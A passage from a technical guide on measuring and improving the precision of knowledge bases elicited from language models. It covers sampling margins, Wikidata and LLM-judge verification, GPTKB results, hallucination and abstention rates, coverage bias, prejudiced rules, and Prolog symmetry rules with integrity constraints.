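Garrido-Merchán and Puente tested their method on 25 topics from history, literature and philosophy, including Homer, Immanuel Kant and the Cold War. They drew ten lines at random from each topic's file of nearly 300 lines and compared all 250 with encyclopedias and academic sources. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the source, 248 lines were correct, or 99.2%. The two errors were a badly formed year in a statement about Thomas Aquinas and a recursive relation. GPT-4.1 made one error, for a score of 99.6%. The one-line difference was not statistically significant in their test (p = 0.56) and is too small to rank the models.

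The scores are impressive, but all 25 topics are famous, so the training text probably repeats the main facts about them many times. A builder who needs facts about a minor philosopher or a rare disease can't assume the same precision.

Some of the lines are also hard to get wrong, such as `concept(theory_of_forms).`, and the "Prolog utilities" in the sample aren't facts about the topic. Garrido-Merchán and Puente don't say how many of the 250 lines were of these kinds. If 150 were, the two errors would be among the other 100, and the precision of the informative facts would be 98%.

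The evaluation doesn't cover rules, because the method produces only facts. It also can't reveal missing facts, because it samples only facts already in the file.

### What a sample of 250 can prove

A sample can have a lower error rate than the whole knowledge base by chance, so an estimate needs a margin of error. Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that 99.2% is correct, plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, using the usual textbook formula. That range extends above 100% because the formula is unreliable for proportions this close to 100%. An exact calculation for two errors in 250 independent checks gives a range of 97.1% to 99.9%.

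They also calculate a more cautious bound with Hoeffding's inequality. It is distribution-free, which means that it holds however the individual results are spread between 0 and 1:

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here *n* is the number of checks and δ is the accepted risk that the true value lies outside the margin. With *n* = 250 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(40)/500) = 0.086, so the lower bound is 99.2 − 8.6 = 90.6%. This is well below the exact 97.1% because the inequality allows for the widest possible spread, whereas results near 100% vary little.

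Both calculations assume that the 250 checks are independent. But ten lines about one topic come from the same few replies, and a model that confuses two people called Thomas may get several lines wrong at once. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample to an effective size:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

*m* is the number of lines per topic, and ρ measures how strongly lines on the same topic tend to be right or wrong together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for always. If ρ were 0.2, the 250 lines would be worth 250 / 2.8 = 89 independent ones, and the cautious bound would fall to about 85%. If ρ were 1, there would be only 25 independent observations and the bound would be 72%, below the 80% that Garrido-Merchán and Puente set out to beat.

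The real dependence was probably weak. Two errors can affect at most two topics, so no file in the sample was bad throughout. Precision above 90% for famous topics of this kind seems well supported. Still, 25 topics are a small basis for predicting precision on another topic, particularly an obscure one.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente also argue that about 258 checks are enough in theory, close to the 250 they made. They assume 10,000 plausible facts and a target error of 5 points, which gives

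N = 200 × ln(400,000) = 200 × 12.9 = 2,580

They dropped a factor of ten, so their sample was about a tenth of the size their formula requires. The formula is stricter than necessary for estimating a single percentage, because it is meant to cover all 10,000 facts at once. Under Hoeffding's inequality, 200 × ln(40) = 738 checks are enough to estimate a file's precision to within 5 points. The theory also counts missing facts as errors, which sampling from the file can't find, however many checks are made.

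### Looking up the facts in Wikidata

A program can do some of the checking. Garrido-Merchán and Puente took 76 facts from GPT-4.1's files on William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and World War II. They used six predicates that seemed easy to check, such as `written_by` and `born_in`. Their program searched Wikidata for the names in each fact, then queried it to check whether the two entries had the stated relation.

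| Result | Facts |
|---|---|
| Wikidata confirmed the fact | 36 |
| Lookup failed, but a person judged the fact correct | 24 |
| Lookup failed, and a person did not rescue the fact | 2 |
| Wikidata had no such statement | 13 |
| The program could not check the predicate | 1 |

The lookups often failed because the program picked the wrong entry. When it searched for "Hamlet", it found the 1948 film, which Shakespeare didn't write. Counting the 24 rescued facts as correct is reasonable. But Garrido-Merchán and Puente then left out the 14 facts in the last two rows and divided 60 by 62 to get their "corrected accuracy" of 96.8%. They had confirmed 60 of the 76 facts, or 79%.

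If all 14 unsettled facts were true, 74 of the 76 would be correct, or 97%, so the true figure for this sample lies between 79% and 97%. It is probably near the top, because Wikidata records few influences between thinkers and none of the nine `influenced_by` facts could be confirmed there. A person could have settled the 14 facts in an afternoon, though. Garrido-Merchán and Puente also describe re-examining failures but not matches, a process that could only raise the score.

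The breakdown by predicate is more useful than the total, although its rows add up to 39 confirmed facts out of 67 instead of the stated 36 out of 76. Wikidata confirmed 20 of 21 birth and death years, but only 9 of 18 authors and 5 of 11 publication dates. These confirmation rates don't measure precision, because a low rate may mean that the model was wrong, that the program chose the wrong entry, or that Wikidata is incomplete.

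### From 31% to 94.5%

The GPTKB crawls cover millions of subjects, most of them obscure, and their reported precision has risen steeply. For the first version, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 triples that GPT-4o-mini had produced. They searched the web for each triple's subject and object and gave the top five snippets to another language model, Llama 3.1 70B. This model had to judge from the snippets, not its own memory, whether the triple was supported. It rated 31% of the triples true and 61% plausible, meaning that the evidence fitted the triple but did not establish it.

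The second and third versions had very different scores:

| Source of the facts | Judge and evidence | True | Plausible | Implausible or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B, five snippets | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B, five snippets | 75% | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.1, 2026 | A person, with web evidence and entity descriptions | 94.5% | 2.5% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1, 2026 | Automatic judge that runs its own searches, with entity descriptions | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
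| GPT-5.1, 2026 | Automatic judges, without entity descriptions | 80.0% | 10.3% | 9.7% |

The models improved. In 2024, Hu and colleagues applied one method to three models on sets of about 20,000 entities each, and the judge rated 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples true, 69% of Llama 3.1 70B's and 78% of GPT-4o's. But the evaluation method also changed. The 2025 judge had three labels instead of four, which may be why the share of false triples rose along with the share of true ones. In 2026, the project added human checkers, more flexible searches and a description of each entity.

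The descriptions make a large difference. When Hu and colleagues hid them from the automatic judge, the share of triples it rated true fell from 92.8% to 80%. People also rated fewer triples true without descriptions. In an earlier trial, which helped the project choose its model, they rated 83.5% of GPT-5.1's triples true. The gap between 83.5% and 94.5% may not be entirely due to the descriptions, because the samples differ.

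A description helps the checker identify the entity. A checker who sees only that *Munich* dates from 2005 will think of the city and reject a true fact about Spielberg's film. However, GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions itself. If it invents a politician, it will also write a matching description, which may make the invented triples look more credible. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk of bias. The higher figure is relevant for a knowledge base that displays the descriptions, as long as somebody has checked those too. In the human sample, 96% of all entities were verifiable, as were 90.5% of those not in Wikidata.

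Even people who see the same evidence sometimes disagree about whether a triple is true. One of the paper's authors labelled the 200 triples behind the 94.5%, and a second author independently labelled 100 of them. They agreed on 90, and the second author rated only 90% of the 100 triples true. With this much disagreement, a claim of 99.2% precision depends heavily on how strict the checker was.

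The second row of the table is for GPT-4.1, the same model that scored 99.6% on Garrido-Merchán and Puente's famous topics. It also scored 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. Ghosh and colleagues sampled 100 triples at each distance from the starting point of its crawl and found that 75% were true on average. Precision stayed roughly constant as the crawl moved outwards, even though fewer and fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata. The gap between 75% and 99.6% may therefore be due less to obscure subjects than to the judge's five snippets and the smaller share of trivially true lines. Errors in the clean-up also lowered the model's score. Of 50 unverified triples that Ghosh and colleagues examined by hand, nine had dubious predicates, probably because the program had merged different relations.

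### How far to trust an automatic judge

A language model can judge thousands of facts for a few dollars, but its verdicts depend on how it searches. Hu and colleagues gave three judges triples without descriptions:

| Judge | Searches | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed wording | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its own wording | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
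| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own wording | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

The three columns average 80.0%, 10.3% and 7.7%, the same figures the project reports for judging without descriptions. The judges roughly agree on the share of true triples, but a fifth of the triples are false according to the first row and hardly any according to the other two.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting a judge's figures with a sample that people have labelled too. The sample yields the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of correct items that it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of incorrect items that it rejects. The judge's accepted facts are a mixture of true ones it recognized and false ones it missed. Solving for the share of true facts gives the standard correction:

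true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 92% of the facts in a knowledge base, and that in the labelled sample it accepted 98% of the true facts but rejected only 70% of the false ones. The corrected precision is (0.92 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.62 / 0.68, or about 91%.

A good knowledge base contains few false facts to test the judge on. In a labelled sample of 200 facts with 95% precision, only ten are false. If the judge rejects seven of those, its specificity could be between 35% and 93%, and the corrected precision between 82% and 93%. A builder could plant more false facts, but these may be easier to spot than a model's own errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using one correction for several models unless there is evidence that the judge is equally reliable on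 all of them.

For a single domain, it is often simpler to have people check the sample and use an automatic judge only to flag suspicious facts.

### High precision with little content

A model can raise its precision by outputting only its highest-confidence claims. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) measured precision and recall for 20 models, not including the newest, in September and October 2026. They prompted each model for triples about 500 random subjects from Wikipedia and compared the triples with each subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Another model, Gemma 4, judged whether the documents supported each triple and whether the triples covered each fact in the documents. Its verdicts matched human verdicts 83% of the time.

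| Model | Precision | Contradicted by the documents | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 2.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 4.7% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 5.8% | 24.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5% | 18.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 4.1% | 34.9% |

GPT-5 Nano, one of the smallest of these models, had the highest precision because it produced few triples. No model's recall was above 35%. Recall was measured against everything in the documents, much of which an expert system would never need, so the models didn't necessarily lack two-thirds of the important facts. But the recall figures show that the most precise model isn't necessarily the best source.

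The fixed vocabulary that an expert system needs has a similar effect. With a list of predicates based on Schema.org, a public vocabulary for web data, GPT-5.4's precision rose from 54.9% to 77.3% and its recall fell from 24.6% to 11.7%. These figures can't be compared with those in the table because the model ran without its reasoning mode.

Precision can be higher for obscure subjects than for popular ones, depending on the model. In a separate test, GPT-5.4's precision was 69% for the least popular subjects and 62% for the most popular, probably because it generated fewer statements about the least popular ones. DeepSeek V3.2's precision was 37% for the least popular subjects and 48% for the most popular. A builder therefore has to measure the chosen model's precision separately for popular and obscure subjects.

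Giordano and Razniewski also prompted three models about 100 things that don't exist, such as an underground railway called "U-Bahn Dresden". Although the models could return an empty list, GPT-5.4 produced triples for 22 of the 100, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

The table's precision figures count a triple as a failure even if the documents don't settle whether it is true, and most of the failures were of this kind. For GPT-5.4, the documents contradicted 4.7% of the triples and didn't settle 28.2%. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) found the same pattern in encyclopedia articles that GPT-5-mini had written from memory. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of the articles' claims were true, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were unverifiable.

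GPT-5-mini's precision is 68% if the unverifiable claims are counted as false, 98% if they are left out, and 99% if they are counted as true. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a second paper on the same encyclopedia, concludes that a model's main failure is "silence, not error". That conclusion depends on not counting the unverifiable claims as errors.

### A procedure for one domain

The target should reflect how many errors the users can tolerate. A crawl with a breadth of 30 and a depth of 2 produces about 25,000 facts. At a precision of 99.2%, it contains

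0.008 × 25,000 = 200 errors

A knowledge base of 25,000 statements that is 95% correct contains 1,250 errors. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) cites two earlier projects as reference points. Yago, a public knowledge base, has a validated accuracy above 95%. Google's Knowledge Vault never went into production, partly because it did not reach 99% accuracy.

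A single average can hide a predicate with low accuracy, so *KGEval* (2016) recommends measuring accuracy for each predicate separately. When Veseli and colleagues tested GPT-4 on random Wikidata subjects, its average precision over 22 relations was 49%, but its precision was 85% for people's native languages, 25% for the instruments they play and 5% for what something is part of.

A builder could therefore divide the facts into those about popular subjects and those about obscure ones, then divide each group by type of predicate: dates and places, authorship and membership, and looser relations such as influence. The number of statements an entity has on Wikidata can serve as a measure of its popularity. Lines such as `concept(plato).` belong in a separate group that is left out of the score, so they can't raise it. The overall precision is then the average precision of the other groups,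 weighted by their size. If 80% of the facts have a precision of 99% and the other 20% have a precision of 75%, the overall precision is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 75 = 94.2%.

The rule for counting unverifiable facts has to be set before checking starts, or the checkers may be tempted to drop inconvenient cases. For an expert system, it makes sense to count these facts as errors at first, because the engine will use them as if they were true. The builder should also publish how many there are, so that readers can recalculate the result under a different rule.

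**The sample size.** Suppose the target is a precision of at least 95% in each of the six groups. The builder wants a test that a group with a precision below 95% would pass at most 5% of the time. If the test allows no errors, it needs *n* checks such that 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05, which gives *n* = 59. But a group with an excellent precision of 99.2% would fail that test more than a third of the time. Allowing one or two errors makes the test fairer at the cost of more checks:

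| Errors allowed | Facts to check | Chance that a group with 99.2% precision passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 62% |
| 1 | 93 | 83% |
| 2 | 124 | 92% |

With two errors allowed, the six groups need 6 × 124 = 744 checks. At two minutes each, this takes about 25 hours.

The calculation assumes one fact per subject. Checking several facts about the same subject is quicker because the checker has already found the sources. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a sampling method that uses this but limits the number of facts per subject. With three facts per subject and ρ = 0.2, the sample must be 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 times as large, or 174 facts per group instead of 124.

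**Rules.** The rules need to be checked separately, because the precision of the facts doesn't predict theirs. Annotators rejected about half of ULogic's rules. If a domain has only a few hundred rules, a specialist can read them all. The builder should also run each rule on the knowledge base and check about ten of its conclusions. Sampling each rule separately prevents a rule that produces thousands of conclusions from dominating the sample.

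**Known answers and missing facts.** The specialist should write the test cases and their answers before seeing the file. Checking the file against a list of essential facts gives a simple measure of recall, and asking the model about a few invented names shows whether it makes up facts. Precision and recall can both be high while an answer is still wrong. For example, a list of eurozone members that omits only Bulgaria has 100% precision and 95% recall, but can still produce a wrong answer about Bulgaria.

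## Finding and repairing wrong, biased and unverifiable content

Sampling estimates how many errors a knowledge base contains, but somebody still has to find and repair them. The repair depends on the kind of error. For example, when a knowledge base lists Bob as Alice's spouse, a logic rule can add the missing entry that Alice is Bob's spouse, but no rule can establish that a pope has died.

| Failure | Example | How to find it | Repair |
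|---|---|---|---|
| Invented thing | A numbered series of officers who don't exist | Search for the name | Delete it and the facts about it |
| Wrong connection between real things | A politician in the wrong constituency | Search for the whole statement | Correct or delete the fact |
| Outdated fact | A dead pope listed as the current one | Compare with a recent source | Update the fact and add dates |
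| Relation stored in one direction | A husband whose wife has no husband | Query in both directions | Add a rule for the other direction |
| Contradiction | Two lengths for one river | Integrity constraint | Look up both statements |
| Skewed coverage | Very few people from China | Compare counts with an outside standard | Elicit or import the missing facts |
| Prejudiced rule | A rule that infers ability from gender | Search for rules that mention groups | Delete the rule or find a relevant condition |
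| Unverifiable statement | An influence that no source mentions | Search finds neither support nor refutation | Keep it apart from confirmed facts |

### Invented things and wrong connections

Invented names often come in series. In the 2024 GPTKB crawl, GPT-4o-mini produced Officer K.I.T.T. XV and Officer K.I.T.T. XVI, as well as Agent 71 and Agent 72. Hu and colleagues could confirm fictional characters less often than real people, and many of the characters had made-up codes or numbers like these. A builder can find such series by removing the numerals from all names and looking for large groups of names that are then identical. Someone then has to separate invented series from real ones, such as the French kings called Louis.

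Most wrong statements are about real things. Of the 50 unverified triples from the GPT-4.1 crawl that Ghosh and colleagues examined by hand, 32 had the wrong object, usually something related to the right answer. For example, one triple lists William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but he represented the 17th district and died in 1901. Only nine of the 50 had a subject that was nonexistent, ambiguous or very obscure.

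Searching for each name separately would not expose the mistake about McKinley, because he and the district both existed. The search has to cover the whole statement, which takes longer and needs a source that mentions both.

### Outdated facts

A model contains no information about events later than its training text. Garrido-Merchán and Puente give the example of a model that described Pope Francis as alive on 7 May 2025, about two weeks after his death.

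The dates in a knowledge base show roughly when its information becomes sparse. Ghosh and colleagues found 232 deaths dated 2024 in the GPT-4.1 crawl, and the monthly count fell below 20 from June, the month of the model's stated training cutoff. The same check works on a smaller file if it contains enough dates.

The model seems to be wrong more often about facts that change frequently. In the same crawl, an automatic judge rated 24.1% of the sports triples and 23.0% of the business triples false, compared with 17.5% for locations. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the numbers and time-sensitive facts in sports and business. Politics had the highest share, at 27.3%, which they suggest is because the model reflects polarized political debate. A simpler explanation may be that office holders change.

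Adding dates to the predicate prevents some of these errors:

```
holds_office(francis, pope, 2013, 2025).
```

This fact stays true, unlike `pope(francis)`. For people still in office, somebody has to check a current source for an end date from time to time, so it helps to keep a list of the predicates that can go out of date. Hu and colleagues also suggest rerunning a crawl with a newer model. That would update some facts but change many others, since even two crawls with the same setup can share only a third of their names.

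### Relations stored in only one direction

An elicited knowledge base often contains a statement but not its reverse. For example, it may include that Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband but not that she was his wife. Of the 318,000 spouse triples in the 2024 GPTKB, only 8,000, or 2.5%, were symmetric, meaning that the reverse statement was also present. Similarly, 61,000 triples named a company's parent, but only 6,000 had a matching triple that listed the company as the parent's subsidiary. In the 2025 version, 16% of spouse triples and 23% of sibling triples were symmetric.

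Part of the cause is the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to answer questions that start from B. Crawls probably make this worse, because a prompt about a famous actor may return the name of a spouse about whom the model has retained nothing else.

Prompting the model again does little to fill the gaps. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 spouse triples whose reverse was missing and prompted GPT-4.1 for the missing triples. It returned the expected name in 9% of cases and nothing in 13%. They describe the other answers as hallucinated, but some of the original triples were probably false, so a few of these answers may have been right.

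A logic rule does better because a reversed spouse statement is true whenever the original is. The automatic judge rated 74% of the crawl's triples about people as true. If spouse triples are about as accurate as the others, a symmetry rule would produce around 74 correct reversed triples out of 100.

### A symmetry rule and a false marriage

The remaining counterparts would be copies of errors. Here is a small example:

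```
spouse(pierre_curie, marie_curie).
spouse(william_king, ada_lovelace).
spouse(charles_babbage, ada_lovelace).
```

Lines 1 and 2 are true. Line 3 is false, but a model could easily make this mistake because many texts mention Ada Lovelace together with Charles Babbage, whose planned computing machine she wrote about. The query `?- spouse(marie_curie, Who).` returns `false`, so the builder adds a symmetry rule:

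```
married(A, B) :- spouse(A, B).
married(A, B) :- spouse(B, A).
```

The new predicate `married` keeps Prolog from swapping the two names endlessly. The query `?- married(marie_curie, Who).` now returns `pierre_curie`. But the engine also derives that Lovelace was married to Babbage, so the false marriage now holds in both directions.

An *integrity constraint* is a condition that a knowledge base must not violate. This one looks for anybody with two spouses:

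```
conflict(Person, A, B) :- married(Person, A), married(Person, B), A @< B.
```

The condition `A @< B` requires the names to be in alphabetical order, so each pair appears only once. The query `?- conflict(Person, A, B).` returns Lovelace with Babbage and King. The symmetry rule copied the error, but it also allowed the constraint to detect the contradiction. If the constraint had used `spouse` instead of `married`, it would have found nothing, because each man has one wife in the file and no line starts with Lovelace.

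The engine can't determine which marriage is false. Both could be true, because people remarry. If the facts included dates, the constraint could apply only to marriages that overlap, but a person would still have to look those up. Once the builder deletes line 3, both false conclusions disappear, because the engine derived them from that line. If the builder had saved the reversed marriages as new facts instead of using a rule, `spouse(ada_lovelace, charles_babbage)` would still be in the file.

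However, constraints only compare statements with each other, so they can't detect an error that nothing else in the file contradicts. If the model had never returned line 2, Babbage would be Lovelace's only husband in the file, and the constraint would not flag the false marriage.

Several other constraints are useful for elicited facts:

- **One value only.** A river has one length. The 2024 GPTKB listed the Elbe under five names, three times with a length of 1,094 km and twice with 1,091 km. A constraint can find this conflict only after somebody has merged the names.
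- **The right type.** In the GPT-4.1 crawl, the objects of `children` were sometimes names and sometimes numbers. A rule that counts someone's children by counting these facts would treat "3" as one child.
- **Fiction and reality.** More than 4,000 family relations in that crawl crossed between fictional characters and real people. For example, the wife of Alexander Hamilton in the play *Hamilton* turned up as a real person.

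A person should decide which relations are symmetric. The clean-up of the GPT-4.1 crawl merged `founder` with `founder of`, so some pairs appeared in both directions. A program that learned symmetry from this data might treat `founder` as symmetric and infer that a company founded a person.

### Skewed coverage

A knowledge base can give a distorted picture of the world even if every statement in it is true. The three GPTKB versions have far more entries for the United States than for China:

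| Version | United States | China | Recorded as female | Recorded as male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 119,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| 2025 | 31.5% | About 1% | 196,000 | 168,000 |
| 2026 | 86,000 | 1,000 | 34,000 | 70,000 |

In the 2025 version, Indians made up 3.6% of the recorded nationalities, although India has about 18% of the world's population. World population is only a rough standard, because the crawl includes people who died long ago. For an expert system, a better standard is the range of cases its users will bring. A medical system for a hospital in Delhi, for example, needs good coverage of the diseases and drugs common there.

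Missing entries matter most when the engine treats missing facts as false. For example, a rule that calls a region scientifically inactive if the file lists no scientists from it would be wrong about many regions. Prompts about the neglected regions or in other languages may fill some gaps. Ghosh and colleagues found that non-English entries formed fairly separate clusters, and that only 22.6% of the paths from an English entry to a non-English one led back to English. If the model has retained little, the facts have to come from another source.

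The gender counts are harder to interpret, because the number of gender triples is a poor measure of how many men and women a knowledge base covers. Only about 22% of the people in the GPT-4.1 crawl had a recorded gender, and among politicians who did, there were 3.12 women for every man. Since most politicians are men, GPT-4.1 probably generated gender triples more often for female politicians. Women also outnumber men across all its gender triples. Ghosh and colleagues see this as a sign of deliberate debiasing, but uneven recording could also explain it. In the 2024 crawl, the gender triples were also mostly female, but when Hu and colleagues guessed gender from first names, 47% came out male and 37% female.

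It also helps to separate how many entries a group has from how those entries describe it. The GPT-4.1 crawl had more membership triples for US Democrats (11,781) than for Republicans (9,452), but the number of positive facts per member, such as awards, was nearly the same (0.359 for Democrats and 0.361 for Republicans).

### Prejudiced rules

A prejudiced rule draws an unjustified conclusion about individuals from their membership of a group. Better coverage doesn't remove such a rule. If a file contains a rule that women are unsuited to engineering and also omits many women engineers, deleting the rule and adding the missing women are separate repairs, and the file needs both.

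Skewed coverage can lead to bad rules, however. Suppose that a builder uses the recorded genders in the GPT-4.1 crawl to write default rules. With 3.12 women per man, 76% of the politicians with a recorded gender are women, which suggests this rule:

```
probably_woman(Person) :- occupation(Person, politician).
```

The rule is false, although it fits the data. A similar rule about nurses would at least have the direction right, since 98% of them were women (39.5 women per man). But if the system used that rule to decide who is suited to nursing, it would treat every male applicant unfairly. Adding exceptions for particular men would not help, because the rule's condition has nothing to do with ability.

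A stereotype can be written in the same format as a fact. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) converts stereotyped sentences from a benchmark of 1,508 sentence pairs into triples of a group, a type of association and a stereotype. Prolog would load a line such as `bad_with(older_people, computers).` without error, just as it would load a fact about penicillin.

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) compares sentences that people and language models wrote for the same task. It measures whether two words occur together more often than chance would predict, with a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

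PMI = log( p(both words) / (p(first word) × p(second word)) )

If 10% of sentences contain "man" and 1% contain "wrestling", both words would appear together in 0.1% of sentences by chance. If they appear together in 0.4%, that is four times the rate expected by chance, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of that ratio, is positive. In both the human-written and the machine-written sentences, the words most strongly associated with men concerned violence, work and physical activity. Someone building a knowledge base could apply the same formula to its concepts.

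Obvious stereotypes may be rarer when the prompt is about social rules. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), GPT-4 avoided stereotypes when prompted for the norms of different cultures. The paper argues that safeguards like GPT-4's probably hide biases without removing them, and cites a study in which models described Arab characters as "poor and struggling". The inference engine uses only what is in the file, so a prejudice that stays hidden in the model can't affect it. But safeguards can also leave gaps in the file, because a refused prompt yields no facts. The paper cites another study in which adding "Muslim" to a prompt made ChatGPT refuse more often.

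The model's explanations may help reveal biased rules. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) reports that stereotypes appeared significantly more often in the reasoning behind wrong answers than right ones. This doesn't prove that the stereotypes caused the errors, but it is a good reason to read the explanation given with a rule about people. These studies cover sentences, norms and reasoning, so we can't use them to estimate what share of elicited logic rules would be prejudiced.

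Explicit rules are easy to search. A program can list every rule with a condition about gender, nationality, religion, age or another group, and a specialist can ask what justifies each one. For example, there is a medical reason for a rule about pregnancy and drug safety, but no reason for one about nationality and honesty. It also helps to replace the group with another one. If the rule then sounds absurd, the original may have sounded plausible only because the stereotype was familiar. A search for group names misses indirect conditions, such as a postcode or a first name that stands in for ethnicity.

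### Statements nobody can confirm

Some statements stay unsettled after a search. Hu and colleagues manually judged 100 triples from the 2025 crawl and found 75 true, 14 false and 11 undecidable. Most of the undecidable ones contained parts that made no sense. More searching can't settle these, so the builder should rewrite or delete them.

Other statements make sense but are matters of opinion. The GPT-4.1 crawl contained 978,000 `notableFor` triples, and two experts may disagree about what a person is notable for. Recording who holds the opinion, as in `considers_notable(britannica, person, achievement)`, produces a claim that a checker can confirm.

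For the rest, the file can mark each fact as confirmed, refuted or unsettled, and the engine can use only the confirmed ones. But when a rule contains `\+`, ignoring an unconfirmed fact can add a conclusion, as with Ana's allergy to penicillins. Facts that block a dangerous conclusion should therefore stay active until somebody refutes them.

### Asking again or asking another model

Repeating a prompt helps find statements that the model produces only occasionally, but it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. A second model may also miss that mistake, because different models often make the same ones.

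Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Models from the same company also shared more errors, but using models from different companies did not guarantee different errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

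To see the effect on a knowledge base, suppose that two models each answer 80% of such questions correctly, and that the builder keeps only the answers on which they agree:

| How the models' errors are related | Both right | Same wrong answer | Precision of agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, wrong options picked at random | 64% | 1.3% | 98% |
| Both wrong on 10% of questions, same option 60% of the time | 70% | 6% | 92% |

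Agreement between the models raises precision in both cases, but by less if they share errors. Disagreement may be more useful, because at least one model must be wrong and a person can check those facts first.

A second model that checks extracted facts should not delete them on its own. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted their wrong answers when it had made the same mistakes. It also underrated more accurate models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A weak judge could therefore remove correct facts that a stronger model supplied.

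### Letting the model abstain

Preventing an error takes less work than finding it later, so a prompt should let the model return nothing. Models differ greatly in how often they do so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test that originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It penalizes wrong answers, because a test without a penalty rewards guessing. When the firm introduced it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one.

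The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which the model guessed, out of those that it did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 20 and declines 20, its rate is 20/40 = 50%. For elicitation, the more important number is the precision of the answers that the model does give:

precision = a / (a + g × (1 − a))

Here *a* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly and *g* is its hallucination rate. The table gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the other three rates from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). It also gives the precision that would follow if the model could answer 60% or only 20% of the questions on a topic:

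| Model | Hallucination rate | Precision if *a* = 60% | Precision if *a* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 97% | 86% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 93% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 72% | 30% |

The precision columns are illustrative, because the rates come from difficult questions and may differ in a particular domain. They show that guessing reduces precision most on obscure topics, where the model has few correct answers to offset the wrong ones.

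A low rate doesn't by itself make a model a good source, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer almost every question. The lowest rate on a 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. But models can guess less without giving fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate.

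The term "hallucination rate" also refers to different measurements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch page first gave 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then 2% later that day. Neither figure is comparable with Artificial Analysis's 51%. The test with invented names gives a builder a more relevant figure for a single domain.

### Searching for sources

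Looking up a statement in an independent source is the only automatic remedy that adds new evidence. GPTKB 2.0 attaches no references to its triples, and Hu and colleagues say that adding them afterwards is difficult at that scale. Adding references is much more practical for a few thousand facts.

The program has to find the source itself instead of asking the model for one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access. Only about half of the laws and other legal norms that the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong norm or did not exist. A false fact with an invented reference is worse than one without a reference, because it looks as if someone has checked it.

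Search can also go wrong. In Garrido-Merchán and Puente's Wikidata check, automatically deleting every fact whose lookup failed would have removed 24 true facts and at most two false ones. Manrique and colleagues also cite a study in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve documents before answering. A search result is therefore most useful when the file stores the retrieved passage, so that a person can compare it with the fact.

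### What expert review costs and misses

Garrido-Merchán and Puente rely on a human expert to correct the remaining errors, and they suggest that this can bring a checked sample to 100% accuracy. They did not measure how many errors an expert overlooks. This gap is serious because a wrong object closely related to the right one looks convincing, and the model's explanation beside it may make it more convincing.

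The Colombian project gives an idea of the work involved. Law students and the project's legal team wrote 1,084 questions, which a legal assistant and three specialists reviewed. The reviewers rejected 42 questions and approved 1,042, but 971 of the approved questions (93%) needed at least one edit. Some of the edits may have been minor. A single specialist covered most areas of law, and the project did not measure whether independent reviewers would have agreed, so the number of remaining errors is unknown.

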